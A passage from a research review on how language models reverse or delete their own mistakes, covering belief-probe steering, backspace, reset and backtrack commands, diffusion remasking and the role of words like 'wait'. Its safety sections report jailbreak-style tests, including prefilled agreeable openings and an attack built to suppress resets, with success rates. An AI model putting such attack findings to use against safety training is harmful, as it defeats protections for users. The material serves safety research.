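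*Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding* (Lu, 2026) independently supports this reading of such probes. Lu collected right and wrong answers from four models and asked each model whether its answer was correct. The informative cases were those where the model misjudged its answer, because a probe that tracks truth should score right answers the model called wrong above wrong answers it called right. The probes mostly did the reverse, even though Lu had trained them on correctness. A direction associated with the model's own judgement also carried over between mathematics and questions about films, while the one associated with actual correctness did not.

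One of Yang and Jia's results complicates this conclusion. They trained a separate probe directly on Llama 8B's right and wrong answers, and it identified the right ones with 81.9% accuracy. The internal states therefore held some sign of the error that the belief probe had missed. The second probe may have learned only what sort of names tend to be wrong answers to such questions. But it may also be that the model registers some errors in a form that doesn't lead to a retraction.

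### Steering the belief

To test whether belief causes retraction, Yang and Jia steered the models along the average difference between right and wrong answers to the general-knowledge questions. They steered only at the last token of the model's answer. The table shows the share of wrong answers that each model retracted.

| Model and questions | No steering | Towards "wrong" | Towards "right" |
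|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, birthplace | 25.8% | 92.7% | 0.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, parent | 14.8% | 76.8% | 2.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, birthplace | 11.2% | 83.6% | 1.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, parent | 2.9% | 70.0% | 0.9% |
| Olmo 2 7B, birthplace | 13.2% | 76.2% | 0.2% |
| Olmo 2 7B, parent | 1.5% | 74.2% | 0.0% |

The words already written were the same in all three conditions, so they can't have stopped the models from retracting. But the steered models lost the ability to choose which answers to retract. Llama's precision on the birthplace questions implies that, without steering, it took back 155 of 601 wrong answers and 17 of 601 right ones. Steered towards "wrong", it took back 557 wrong answers and 523 right ones. The experiment shows that low belief triggers retraction, but not how a model could come to have low belief specifically in its wrong answers. Yang and Jia got a more useful result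 by using the second probe to choose which way to steer each answer, which gave 74% recall at 81% precision.

This study also comes closest to recording true mid-sentence reversals, because the models continue writing directly after a bare name. In one steered example, a model answers "Sterling K. Brown" and then turns the name into the subject of a sentence saying that he isn't from Johannesburg, which both reverses course and acknowledges the mistake.

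Models also change course mid-sentence without steering. Among Llama's unsteered retractions on the birthplace training questions, 18% turned the name into a possessive, such as a footballer's name followed by "'s teammate". Only 1% of the answers it didn't retract took this form. As with "Sydney's smaller rival", the judge counted this as a retraction, although it doesn't strictly acknowledge an error. Changing course is unusually easy after a bare name, which can become a subject or a possessive, and a model has fewer ways to do it after "The capital of Australia is Sydney".

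Steering can also make a model reverse course partway through a longer sentence. Yang and Jia took 188 school mathematics problems that Llama had got wrong, and steered it at the first wrong token and the nine before it. In one problem, a computer restarts during a download, which then has to begin again. Llama had written that the user must download "the remaining 60%". When steered towards "wrong", it continued the same sentence with "but", wrote that the download had to start from the beginning, and then used the full file size.

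Overall, steering towards "wrong" led to the right answer in 37.8% of these problems. Steering towards "right" did so in 17.6%, presumably because any disturbance can make a model abandon faulty reasoning. The difference of about 20 percentage points therefore better estimates the effect of lower belief.

### How belief reaches the text

A model's belief about whether its answer is correct affects retraction partly by influencing whether it keeps writing. On the birthplace questions, Llama without steering stopped right after the name in 74.1% of answers. Steering it towards believing the answer was wrong cut that share to 0.2%, and steering it towards believing the answer was right raised it to 98.7%. When a model continues, it often adds a fact such as the person's birthplace, which can show that the name doesn't fit the question.

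To remove this effect, Yang and Jia added the word "is" after the name, so that the model had to continue. Llama's recall on the birthplace questions rose from 25.8% to 57.4% without any steering, but it didn't improve on the parent questions. Qwen's results are another reason to doubt that continuing is enough, since the model stopped after the name in only 0.3% of the birthplace questions but retracted just 11.2% of its wrong answers.

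The other pathway runs through attention. Even with "is" in place, steering towards "wrong" raised Llama's recall on the birthplace questions to 97.2%, and the model drew more heavily on the name when choosing the next words. Attention involves weights, which set how much a later position takes from an earlier one, and value vectors, which are the content it takes. Yang and Jia copied each from a steered run into an unsteered one. Copying the weights from selected attention heads raised recall only to 59.4%, while copying the value vectors raised it to 97.8%. The effect therefore came mostly from the content that the answer's state passed on to later words, rather than from how strongly they attended to it. On the parent questions, the value vectors accounted for less of the effect, producing a recall of 55.7% compared with 82.3% under full steering.

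Kumaran and colleagues found a similar signal in both Gemma 3 27B and Qwen2.5-7B. The model's state at the line break after an answer predicted whether it would later reject that answer, even before it reached the request to check it. They then corrupted the answer so that Gemma could no longer detect its errors, and found that restoring the original state at the line break alone recovered about 74% of that ability. Models therefore seem to evaluate an answer as soon as it is complete, whether or not they are asked to. The evaluation is often wrong, as Gemma's 68% endorsement rate shows.

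### Whether the two explanations conflict

Role could affect correction by changing the model's belief. The model might treat text in a user's message as more doubtful than the same text in its own turn, and that doubt might then lead to a correction. If so, Tsui's steering works because it lowers the model's belief in the error.

Alternatively, the model might detect the error equally well in both places, but role might determine whether that affects what it writes. Yang and Jia's steering results make a strict version of this unlikely. When steered toward low belief in its answer, the model retracted it at least 70% of the time even though the answer was in its own turn, so role can't simply block retraction. Role could still weaken the effect of belief on retraction, or influence correction separately.

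Neither study measured the other's direction, but the two would be easy to combine because both steered Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-7B at the last token of the wrong text. The interventions also overlap in Llama, where Tsui changed layer 13 and Yang and Jia changed layers 6 to 14.

A joint experiment would use the model's own wrong answers that it could recognise as wrong, with right answers as a control. Each answer would appear in three places: in the current assistant turn, in the assistant's previous turn followed by a new header, and in a user's message. If most of the improvement came with the new header, a fresh turn would matter more than authorship. If it came only with the user's message, role would matter more. To study mid-sentence reversal, the researchers would also need a version of the first condition that cuts the answer off before the end of the sentence.

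They would then steer along the role direction while holding the belief score at its original value. Suppose a model corrects "Sydney" 20% of the time in its own turn, and role steering raises this to 60%. If the rate falls back to 20% when the belief score is held fixed, role acts through belief, but if it stays at 60%, role affects the text separately from belief. The cases where the model answered correctly would show whether role steering helps it find its mistakes or, like belief steering, makes it take back "Canberra" as readily as "Sydney".

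## The view that models need a way to delete what they have written

Almost every reversal described so far leaves the wrong words in place. A person who had typed "The capital of Australia is Sydney" would delete "Sydney", and readers would never see the mistake. The third view is that models stick with bad sentences because they can only add words, so they must either continue with the error or interrupt the sentence to correct it.

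Zhang, Chi and colleagues (2024) write in *Backtracking Improves Generation Safety* that "there is no taking back tokens that have been generated". Cundy and Ermon (2023) add in *SequenceMatch* that a bad token may have no natural continuation, so even a model trained to return to ordinary text may be unable to. A delete command could also help if models seldom break off because edited prose seldom does. The command never occurs in prose, so developers can train models to use it more often without having to overcome that pattern.

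A delete command can't be strictly necessary, since the models that Yang and Jia steered took back most of their wrong answers without one. It might still help, but only if the model deletes the right words.

Researchers have built several versions. The table shows how each would handle the example, assuming "Sydney" is a single token. In every case the finished answer is "The capital of Australia is Canberra."

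| Design | What the model writes | Can it still read "Sydney" afterwards? |
|---|---|---|
| Backspace (2023) | The capital of Australia is Sydney *(backspace)* Canberra | No |
| Reset (2024) | The capital of Australia is Sydney *(reset)* The capital of Australia is Canberra | Yes |
| Backtrack and replace (2025) | The capital of Australia is Sydney *(backtrack)* Sydney *(replace)* Canberra | Yes |
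| Backtrack by a number (2026) | The capital of Australia is Sydney *(type of error) (backtrack by 1)* Canberra | Yes |

The last three designs were built to remove unsafe text, and none has been shown to catch a wrong capital, so the example shows only their format.

### Deleting one token at a time

Cundy and Ermon gave Llama 2 7B a backspace command. When the model outputs it, the software removes the last token and its cached internal states, and the model continues as if the token had never been there.

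Ordinary text contains no backspaces, so researchers inserted a random token, then a backspace, before the original next word at a small fraction of positions in the training text. For example, "The capital of Australia is" might be followed by "teapot", a backspace and "Canberra".

They also changed what training penalises. Standard training scores a model only on real text, so it has no direct say in what the model does after writing something that no real text contains. Cundy and Ermon compared real text with text the model had written itself. Leaving out some weighting, their measure can be written as

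penalty = Σ (p − q)² / (2(p + q))

where p is how often a partial text and the next action occur together in the training data, and q is how often they occur in the model's own writing. If a combination never occurs in the data, p is 0 and the penalty is q/2. The model therefore pays for straying in proportion to how often it does so.

The new objective seems to have mattered more than the backspace. On MAUVE, which measures how closely a collection of generated text resembles human writing (1 is best), the standard model scored 0.85. Adding the backspace to standard training gave 0.84, and the full method gave 0.91. A different method that penalises repetition, with no backspace, scored 0.89.

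The full method also did better on arithmetic in unusual number bases. In four printed examples, Cundy and Ermon started the model's answer with wrong digits, and the model deleted them every time. But its new answer wasn't always right. In one example, the correct answer was 4407 and the supplied digits began with 5. The model deleted the 5 but then wrote 4417.

There is a reason to expect this. Once the software has erased "Sydney" and its states, the model is exactly where it was before, with the same chance of writing "Sydney" again. If it keeps drawing and deleting until it keeps a city, the chance of ending on a given city is

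final chance ∝ chance of writing it × (1 − chance of deleting it)

A backspace helps only to the extent that the model deletes wrong tokens more often than right ones. In the earlier example, the model had a 66% chance of writing Canberra, 24% of writing Sydney and 10% of writing Melbourne. If it deletes the wrong cities half the time and never deletes Canberra, Canberra's final share rises to 80%. If it deletes all three half the time, Canberra's share stays at 66% and the deleting only wastes computation.

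*Reviser* measured this directly in small models of 100 and 300 million parameters. The training data included wrong tokens copied from nearby text, each followed immediately by a deletion and the right token. The test then inserted a token as if the model had just generated it.

| Planted token | Chance that the model deletes it next |
|---|---|
| A repeat of the token before it | 85–87% |
| A token from nearby text, as in training | 51–53% |
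| A random token | 14–19% |
| A plausible substitute | 5% |
| The correct token | 4% |

"Sydney" is a plausible substitute for "Canberra". With deletion rates of 5% for the wrong cities and 4% for the right one, the formula above leaves Canberra's share at 66%. Larger models know more and might do better, but these results show that a model can learn to use a delete key without learning to find factual errors.

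Which tokens the models deleted depended heavily on the errors they were trained on. After a shorter training run with errors copied from nearby text, a model deleted repeated tokens 82% of the time and random ones 16% of the time. With errors drawn from the whole vocabulary, the figures were 15% and 43%.

### Discarding the draft

Zhang and colleagues took a simpler approach, giving the model a reset command it can use once per answer. Everything before the command disappears from the finished answer, but the model can still read it while writing the replacement, which a model with a backspace cannot do.

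Their training data paired requests with one safe and one unsafe answer. A safety classifier found a point by which the unsafe answer had become recognisably unsafe, and the researchers cut it there. The first stage of training minimised

loss = −log p(reset, safe answer | request, unsafe opening) − log p(safe answer | request)

The first term trains the model to reset after an unsafe opening, and the second trains it to give the safe answer from the start. Neither term rewards the model for writing the unsafe opening, which would have made such openings more common.

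After this stage, Llama 3 8B used the reset in only 0.2% of its answers to the safety tests. The second stage used direct preference optimisation on pairs of answers. In one kind of pair, the preferred answer started unsafely, reset and became safe, while the rejected answer stayed unsafe. In the other kind, the preferred answer was safe throughout, while the rejected answer started safely, reset and became unsafe. After this, Llama reset in 49.9% of its answers. The whole training set had 13,627 pairs, of which 1,367 concerned safety.

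The table shows the share of harmful requests that led to an unsafe answer, both for the resulting models and for models trained on the same data without resets.

| Test | Llama 3 8B, without → with resets | Gemma 2 2B, without → with resets |
|---|---|---|
| Always taking the top-scoring token | 5.2% → 1.5% | 10.8% → 6.1% |
| One answer at temperature 1 | 14.4% → 2.8% | 25.2% → 7.6% |
| At least one unsafe answer in ten | 66% → 16% | over 80% → 39% |
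| Prefilled with an agreeable opening | 85.0% → 2.6% | 50.4% → 11.6% |

The last row comes closest to testing reversal, because the model has to abandon an opening that already commits it to helping. Llama reset in 98.9% of those cases. Resets also remained fairly effective against an attack designed to suppress them, which succeeded 21.0% of the time against Llama with resets and 73.0% of the time against Llama without them.

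Many of the resets were unnecessary. Llama gave unsafe answers to only about 5% of these requests without resets, yet it discarded about half of its drafts with them. In one example, a user asks for a manifesto calling for violence, and the model writes "Sure," and resets. This reset comes mid-sentence but before the model has revealed anything, so it looks more like a second chance to choose the first word than an escape from a harmful passage.

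On these safety tests, users waited about a second longer on average for the first words they could keep, and the system produced useful text about 12% more slowly. Slightly lowering the score of the reset command removed most of the delay and kept safety at a similar level. The models almost never reset on ordinary requests. Zhang and colleagues warn that models may find factual and reasoning errors harder to detect than unsafe text, which is consistent with how rarely plausible substitutes were deleted in *Reviser*.

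### Going back to a chosen point

A reset is wasteful if a model has written pages of good code and one offensive comment. In *BSAFE*, Sel, Li and colleagues (2025) trained models to replace only the faulty passage. The model writes a backtrack command, repeats the passage word for word to mark it for removal, writes a replace command and then writes the new text.

For training data, they had Gemma 2 27B write 128,000 questions and answers with harmful passages at various points, each paired with a safe replacement. As with the reset, the objective rewarded the repair but not the harmful passage. Each safety policy could have its own command, so a developer could, for example, make the model quicker to remove insults without affecting medical advice.

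The main test used 100 answers that began helpfully, turned harmful, and were cut off partway through the harmful passage. The instruction-tuned version of Gemma 2 9B continued harmfully in 52% of them, compared with 45% with a reset method and 9% with the new method. The 45% may not apply to a true reset command, because Sel and colleagues attribute the reset method they tested to Qi and colleagues, whose training teaches a model to refuse partway through an answer without deleting anything.

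The method left scores on mathematics problems almost unchanged but made ordinary conversation worse. In a follow-up, *Reinforcement Learning with Backtracking Feedback*, Sel, Keshava and colleagues (2026) had another model compare chat answers from a standard model and one trained on the earlier kind of data. The model trained on that data won only 28.2% of the comparisons. The researchers blamed the data's generic questions and answers.

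The follow-up therefore started from good answers written by the model being trained and inserted harmful passages into them. The original answer supplied both the point to return to and a natural continuation. This brought the win rate back to 49.4%. The new command also replaced the repetition with the type of violation and the number of tokens to remove, which saved an average of 72.6 tokens per correction.

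After 300,000 such examples, the researchers used reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own answers and receives a reward for each. A second language model judged whether the text was unsafe and whether any deletion was justified.

| What the model did | Reward |
|---|---|
| Wrote a safe answer without backtracking | +1 |
| Wrote something unsafe and left it in | −1 |
| Removed something unsafe and continued well | +1 |
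| Removed something unsafe and continued badly | −0.2 |
| Removed something safe | −0.5 |

These rewards determine how suspicious a model should be before it deletes. Suppose a passage has probability q of being unsafe, the rest of the answer is safe, and the model always continues well after deleting. Then

expected reward for leaving it in = (1 − q) − q = 1 − 2q

expected reward for deleting it = q − 0.5(1 − q) = 1.5q − 0.5

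The two are equal at q = 3/7, so deleting is the better choice for the model once the probability passes about 43%. If half of its new continuations are bad, the threshold rises to about 52%. The rewards also give a model little reason to avoid writing an unsafe passage, because a successful repair earns as much as an answer that was safe throughout.

On harmful requests from a collection of chats, the trained models gave unsafe answers 1–2% of the time, compared with 24–28% for standard models. In one ablation, blocking the backtracking commands raised the rate from 1% to 18%, and blocking them only in the middle of answers raised it to 7%. So the models did delete text partway through answers, and much of the improvement depended on deletion. The 18% may overstate how much deletion matters, though, since a model trained to delete text may be more likely to start an unsafe answer.

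Deletion can also work when the model doesn't find the error itself. Lavrenko and Molodnitskaia (2026), in *Answer Engineering*, used rules based on a medical protocol to rewrite a model's reasoning as it was being produced, so that the model continued from the corrected text. On constructed cases of sudden hearing loss, the share of answers that followed the protocol rose from 25.1% to 83.5% for the target condition and from 58.9% to 77.9% for a contrasting one. The model kept to the corrected reasoning, but someone had to write rules that could recognise the errors, which is feasible for a narrow protocol and much harder for open conversation.

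### Models that fill in blanks

Diffusion language models can fill in words out of order, rather than writing from left to right. In the common masked type, the answer starts as a row of blanks, called masks. At each step, the model predicts a token for every blank, fills in the ones it is most confident about, and repeats with those tokens in place. It might fill in "capital" and "Australia" first, then "Sydney", and later the words around them.

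In standard use, a token stays fixed once a diffusion language model has filled it in, as *When Should Diffusion Language Models Reconsider Their Commitments?* (2026) explains, even though the format makes every token look provisional. *Revise, Don't Freeze* (2026) points out that the model still makes new predictions for the filled positions at every step, but the software ignores them.

Researchers have proposed ways for models to revise what they have written. *Remask, Don't Replace* (2026) distinguishes overwriting a token directly from turning it back into a mask to be filled again. Neither method changes the number of positions, which is awkward if "Sydney" takes one token and its replacement takes two. *Beyond Replacement* (2026) therefore also gives the model commands to insert and delete positions.

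*BackPlay* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses remasking. It leaves the diffusion model unchanged and trains a small additional network to estimate the probability that each filled token is correct. To create training examples, it takes the model's predictions from an early stage, when most of the text is blank, and inserts them into a later stage, when more of the correct text is in place. The network learns to identify tokens that looked reasonable early on but no longer fit. For example, "Sydney" might look fine next to "capital" and "Australia", but not once "a planned inland city" has appeared after it.

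The network checks the text at intervals while the model is writing. In the smaller of the two models tested, it checked every fourth step and remasked at most two tokens, and only those with an estimated error probability above 75%. The software also keeps a short list of recently remasked positions and leaves them alone for a while. Otherwise the model could repeatedly refill a blank with the same token because the surrounding text hadn't changed. A model that uses a backspace has the same problem after erasing "Sydney".

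The gains were largest when the model filled several blanks at once, which is faster but causes more mistakes because the model predicts each of those tokens independently of the others. With four tokens per step, accuracy on school mathematics rose from 56.2% to 67.5%, and the average number of passes through the model rose from 40 to 50. With one token per step, accuracy rose only from 75.4% to 76.7%, while the number of passes rose from 160 to 246.

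A control experiment suggests that part of the benefit comes simply from having another try. When the software remasked tokens at random, accuracy with four tokens per step rose to 63.1%, which was about 60% of the full gain. Choosing the right tokens to remask accounted for the rest of the gain and needed fewer passes.

Letting a model rewrite a wrong answer may not be enough if the reasoning that supports it stays in place. Liao and Li (2026), in *The Answer Is Not the State*, tested this with diffusion models that wrote a rationale and an answer for multiple-choice questions that required combining facts. The researchers inserted the relevant facts at step 20 of 32, then at step 24 remasked the answer alone, both the answer and the rationale, or nothing.

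| What the researchers reopened | Accuracy with correct evidence |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 41.3% |
| The answer | 55.6% |
| The answer and the rationale | 96.7% |

When only the answer was reopened, the models often used the old rationale to reach the same choice again, even when they had the correct facts. In the running example, deleting "Sydney" would help little if the text before it still included the claim that the capital must be the largest city. Reopening only part of the rationale helped less than reopening everything, which reached 99% accuracy in a test where the best partial method reached 70%.

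Reopening everything made the models respond to new evidence, but did not make them better at judging whether it was true. When the researchers inserted false evidence instead, accuracy fell to 8.7% and the models chose the planted wrong answer 90.0% of the time. The effect also varied between models. On questions with free-form answers, reopening the rationale as well as the answer gave an advantage of 46 percentage points in one model, 63 in another and only 1 in a third, after subtracting the change that occurred without evidence.

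This result limits what the ability to delete text can do for a model. The model has to delete enough text to remove what caused its error, and the mistaken word may be only the last and smallest part of that text.

### The case for correcting in the open

Deletion works best if nobody has read the deleted words. Chat assistants usually show text as they produce it, so a system that can delete text must either remove words already on the screen or delay showing them until it is unlikely to delete them.

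Sel and colleagues choose the second option. Their software keeps a small buffer of unseen text and removes the unwanted tokens from it. The buffer has to be at least as long as the passage the model might delete, or the start of a long harmful passage could reach the user. Their figures for hosted models imply speeds of roughly 20 to 30 tokens per second, so holding back 100 tokens would delay an answer by three to five seconds.

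Words deleted after a reader has seen them may still influence the reader, as abandoned misreadings did in the experiments by Christianson and colleagues. Someone who reads "Sydney" and looks back to find "Canberra" may not notice the change, and has no indication that the first version was wrong. A visible correction shows both the error and that the model was unreliable on this point, which is useful to anyone deciding whether to check the rest of the answer.

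The argument is weaker for dangerous instructions, because a visible correction leaves them on the screen. In that case, the best outcome is for the system to remove the passage before it appears.

*Micro Language Models Enable Instant Responses* describes a two-model system that has to correct itself where users can see it. The small model, with 8 to 30 million parameters, fits in a watch or a pair of glasses and immediately shows the first four to eight words of an answer. A larger model on a remote server then takes over, mid-sentence if necessary. On a small test board, the first four words took 55 milliseconds. The system cannot withdraw the opening words because its purpose is to show them immediately.

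Between 3.7% and 8.4% of openings needed repair. The researchers wrote instructions for three styles, which for "The capital of Australia is Sydney" might produce something like this:

- **Explicit:** "Correction: the capital is Canberra."
- **Natural:** "Well, that's the famous one, but the capital is actually Canberra."
- **Humorous:** "At least, Sydney would like to think so. The capital is Canberra."

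In a study with 15 participants, people strongly preferred the natural and humorous styles to the explicit one. Visible repair did little harm to the overall impression. Participants rated the combined system equal to the large model alone in 49% of comparisons, better in 28% and worse in 23%.

The larger model was correcting another model's words and had instructions for doing so, so these results don't show that a model can catch its own mistakes. People's preferences also don't show which style informs them best. A smooth repair is pleasant to read partly because it draws less attention to the error, but this may also make the repair easier to miss. Researchers could compare the styles by showing people each kind of correction, including a silent deletion, and asking them an hour later what the capital of Australia is.

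## Whether words such as "wait" and "however" cause the reversal or report it

Most visible corrections contain a word such as "no", "wait" or "however". In "The capital of Australia is Sydney, no, Canberra", the "no" may cause the switch to Canberra, because the most plausible continuation after it is a different city. But the model's internal states may have shifted away from Sydney before it wrote "no", in which case the word only reflects a change that was coming anyway.

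A developer can get a model to correct itself more often by making it write "wait" more often, but only if such words cause corrections rather than just report them. Otherwise, the model will write the extra words without correcting anything.

Researchers can test whether a word such as "wait" causes a reversal or only reports it by adding or removing the word. A "Wait" that a researcher adds leads to the same computation as one the model generates after the same text, because the model keeps no record of who chose a token. The word is a cause if models correct more errors when researchers add it, and only a report if they correct just as many when researchers stop them from writing it.

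### Adding "Wait" after an error

Tsui ran the first half of this test in *Self-Correction Bench*. Reasoning models often begin with a marker when their own turn contains an error. QwQ-32B, for example, began with "Wait" 77% of the time after the errors in harder mathematics. Tsui therefore added "Wait" after the same errors for the 14 models that don't reason before answering, and let them continue. Their blind spot shrank by 89.3% on average, without any training. "But" and "However" also helped, though less.

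| Error set | No added word | "However" | "But" | "Wait" | Error in the user's turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial questions | 49.9% | 89.7% | 92.2% | 95.7% | 91.0% |
| School mathematics | 18.3% | 60.2% | 61.1% | 79.6% | 88.1% |
| Harder mathematics | 20.0% | 43.8% | 43.0% | 50.4% | 62.0% |

So for these errors, the word is a cause. The results behind the 89.3% vary by task and model. On the trivial questions, models did better after "Wait" than when the error was the user's, which offsets a remaining blind spot of about 19% on the harder mathematics. On the harder problems, "Wait" raised Llama 3.3 70B from 24.6% to 46.0%, above its 35.9% when the error was in the user's turn. Phi-4 rose from 9.2% to 32.8%, less than half of its 71.4% when the error was in the user's turn.

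Some ordinary models matched their reasoning counterparts when "Wait" was added. With reasoning off, Qwen3-14B averaged 11.7% correct over the three sets, and adding "Wait" raised that to 86.8%. It averaged 84.3% with reasoning on.

"Wait" hardly moves the model's states along the role direction. In Llama 3.1 8B, the shift was equivalent to steering at a strength of 0.09, whereas Tsui had needed strengths of 3 to 5. Tsui suggests that "Wait" works through an association learned from ordinary text, where people who write "wait" usually then re-examine something. If so, the model needs no prior sign of an error, because the word makes it likely to re-examine what it wrote and find the mistake. This would also explain why "But" and "However" had less effect, since a writer can use either without revising the earlier claim.

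An added word also prevents the model from ending its turn, as the model in the "1 + 1" example did. Yang and Jia found that adding "is" after a name more than doubled Llama 3.1 8B's retractions on one set of questions. Tsui compared the markers with no added word but not with a neutral word such as "Also", so part of the gain may come from the model continuing to write. That can't explain the whole gain, because "However" also keeps the model writing but was 19 percentage points less effective than "Wait" on school mathematics.

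### What doubt does to right answers

Tsui added the markers only after errors. If "Wait" prompts a model to re-examine whatever came before, it might also lead the model to abandon a correct answer.

Even a small loss on right solutions would matter, because most answers in ordinary use are right. On school mathematics, adding "Wait" gained about 61 points on wrong solutions. If it lost 10 points on right ones, adding it to every answer would help overall only if more than 10/(61 + 10), or about 14%, of the answers were wrong. A model that was right 95% of the time would score about 6 points lower.

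Theron provides the closest evidence on how large the effect of such words might be. Besides replacing the models' stated confidence, Theron tried adding a sentence that said "Wait" and named the step that contained an error. This raised the success rate of all four models, with Phi-4's rising from 3.0% to 43.0%. But the sentence gives the model more information than a bare "Wait" does, and Theron, too, added it only after faulty steps.

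The replaced confidence figures are more informative because Theron also tried them after correct steps. The table shows how often the models reached the right answer when the figure was 95% and when it was 10%. The models were not told to act on the figure. The last column gives the precision an outside monitor would need to break even.

| Model | After a faulty step, 95% → 10% | After a correct step, 95% → 10% | Break-even precision |
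|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 21.2% → 27.5% | 92.6% → 89.1% | 36% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10.6% → 20.8% | 81.8% → 68.8% | 56% |
| Mistral 7B | 4.7% → 8.4% | 69.7% → 62.1% | 67% |
| Phi-4 | 2.0% → 24.5% | 93.8% → 75.7% | 45% |

Doubt repaired some errors and created others in every model. Phi-4's figures rest on only 25 problems, because it solved most of the rest too reliably for them to be useful. The risk also grows with the length of the solution. A monitor that raises a false alarm at 5% of correct steps has a 23% chance of raising at least one in the first five.

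With the 10% figure and the instruction to re-examine work at low confidence, Qwen used phrases such as "wait" and "let me recalculate" in 42% of its continuations after correct steps and 47% after faulty ones. Llama used them in 92% of its continuations in both cases. The phrases therefore reported the doubt that Theron had injected and carried almost no information about whether the step was wrong.

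The models seldom produced such doubt themselves. At the step where they first went wrong, their average stated confidence was between 95% and 100%. It fell by ten points or more at 8.7% of Llama's errors and at less than 2% of the other models' errors. Stated confidence was little better than chance at distinguishing faulty steps from sound ones at the same position, with scores between 0.50 and 0.56, where 0.5 is chance. However, a percentage in brackets may be a poor measure of a model's internal states, which Theron didn't examine.

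Correction words can also become more common while successful corrections become rarer. When Theron replaced Phi-4's own confidence figures with 95%, the share of continuations with correction words rose from 0.5% to 20.5%, while right answers after faulty steps fell from 3.0% to 2.0%. Phi-4's stated confidence is usually close to 100%, so perhaps even 95% is a sign that something is wrong.

### What a model has to know to use "however"

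Adding "However" can help only if the model has learned what kind of statement belongs after it. Early tests measured the reverse, whether a model could fill in a missing connective from the text on both sides. Pandia, Cong and Ettinger (2021), in *Pragmatic competence of pre-trained language models through the lens of discourse connectives*, tried this on eight models, all tiny by current standards. The best model picked the original word from 66 candidates in 66% of natural passages and in 51% of the concessive ones.

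They then wrote 30 pairs of short stories that differed in one detail. In one pair, Mr Brown needs glasses and shoes, and the glasses are more urgent. If he heads for the optician, "therefore" fits, and if he heads for the shoe shop, "however" does. The smallest model chose a concessive word like "however" in 90% of the stories that called for one, but also in 90% of the stories that didn't, and it got no pair right. Only one of the eight models got more pairs right than the 25% expected by chance, and it got 30%.

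*DISCOSENSE* (Bhargava and Ng, 2022) tested whether models could choose the best ending for a passage after a given connective. In its example, a waitress was very nice but kept forgetting things. The best ending after "For example" is that she took forever to bring the beer and fries, while the best after "However" is that she remembered the extra garlic butter. The models struggled with such choices. A model that has just written a wrong answer and then "However" faces the same task, since it must continue with a statement that goes against that answer.

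Current models use these words fluently but may not be able to reason from them. Brubaker, Sheffield and colleagues (2025) tested this in *WUGNECTIVES* with invented words, so that the models couldn't rely on what they knew about the world.

| Sentence | Are wugs leafy vegetables? |
|---|---|
| Because I love leafy vegetables, I prefer wugs to daxes. | Yes |
| Because I hate leafy vegetables, I prefer wugs to daxes. | No |
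| Although I hate leafy vegetables, I prefer wugs to daxes. | Yes |
| Although I love leafy vegetables, I prefer wugs to daxes. | No |

In a test of 17 open models with up to 14 billion parameters, 13 beat chance by at least five points on the causal sentences. All 17 were at chance on the concessive sentences. That includes a model trained to reason, which did best on every other kind of connective. Larger models did no better than smaller ones, and how common a connective is in ordinary text didn't predict how well the models handled it.

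A model can write "Sydney is the largest city; however, the capital is Canberra" because it already has both facts, and the clash between them makes "however" likely. In the wug example, one fact is missing, and the model has to infer it from "although". The speaker hates leafy vegetables and would normally prefer something else. "Although" means that the preference goes against this, so the wugs must be the leafy vegetables.

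A model could also take a shortcut by ignoring the connective and answering "yes" to "love" and "no" to "hate". This gets every "because" sentence in the table right and every "although" sentence wrong. Some models scored below chance when "although" or "even though" opened the sentence, which fits this explanation. Scores near 50% could mean that a model uses the shortcut only some of the time or gives the same answer to almost everything.

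When Brubaker and colleagues replaced the invented words with real ones such as mangos and kale, accuracy rose, especially in the larger models, although concessive sentences remained the hardest. Similarly, a model that has written "The capital of Australia is Sydney. However," can use what it knows about Canberra and doesn't have to infer anything from the connective alone. The failure on invented words is therefore compatible with Tsui's finding that "However" roughly tripled accuracy on school mathematics.

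The test has limits. Its intended answers treat each property as all or nothing, but someone who says "Although I love tall buildings, I prefer Austin to New York" may only mean that Austin has fewer of them. The best current models are also far larger than any of the 17 tested.

### A model that restarts while it is pushed off topic

In the experiment by McKenzie and colleagues, words such as "wait" seem at first to report the reversal. The researchers steered the model at every token of its answer. In one case, they asked Llama 3.3 70B how to calculate a probability while boosting a feature for body positions. The model wrote about standing, sitting and lying down, then "Wait, I made a mistake!", and then gave a mostly sound explanation. The judge scored the first attempt 0 and the second 75. The second attempt still contained a stray mention of Snell's law, which describes how light bends,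 because the steering had never stopped.

Llama 3.3 70B restarted in 7.4% of 4,877 steered answers, and about half of those restarts (3.8% of all answers) improved the answer. The four smaller models restarted in at most 1.2% of answers. Without steering, none of the models restarted in 7,892 attempts. McKenzie and colleagues can't say whether size, architecture or training explains the difference. The effect appears only within a narrow range of steering strengths, because weak steering leaves nothing to correct and strong steering reduces the text to repetition. The source of the steering direction matters less, since directions taken from random Wikipedia articles gave a similar rate of 3.6%.

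Researchers looked for features involved in the restarts by pairing Llama's ordinary answers with the wrong questions and picking out 26 features whose activity distinguished these pairs from the matched ones. In 146 answers with a restart, these features were on average 4.4 times as active during the off-topic stretch as in answers with no restart, and their activity declined afterwards. The activity of another group of features, whose labels refer to things like apologies and mistakes, began to rise shortly before the restart and peaked just after it.

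Switching off the 26 features cut the restart rate by a quarter, from 7.4% to 5.5%. When random, similarly active features were switched off instead, the rate was 7.9%. On 20 new questions, the rate fell from 9.6% to 5.9%, although that is a drop from only about 23 restarts to 14. So some of what determines whether the model writes "Wait" is present in its states before the word appears.

It is less clear what these features represent. Eight of the 26 were more active when the answer matched the question, the opposite of what an off-topic detector should do. Yet on the new questions, switching off those eight alone reduced restarts at least as much as switching off the other 18. On the original questions, three quarters of the restarts still occurred with all 26 switched off.

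### Reading the text is enough

By the time a model restarts, the off-topic text is already in the prefix, so the earlier activity may just be a response to that text. To check this, McKenzie and colleagues ran a control in which they placed the first 500 to 2,000 characters of steered answers at the start of the same model's answer and let it continue without steering.

| Condition | Answers with a restart | Restarts that improved the answer |
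|---|---|---|
| Unsteered, after 500 characters of off-topic text | 7.0% | about 95% |
| Unsteered, after 1,100 characters | 13.5% | about 95% |
| Unsteered, after 1,500 characters | 11.3% | about 95% |
| Unsteered, after 2,000 characters | 11.9% | about 95% |
| Steered throughout, same questions | 2–3% | about 50% |

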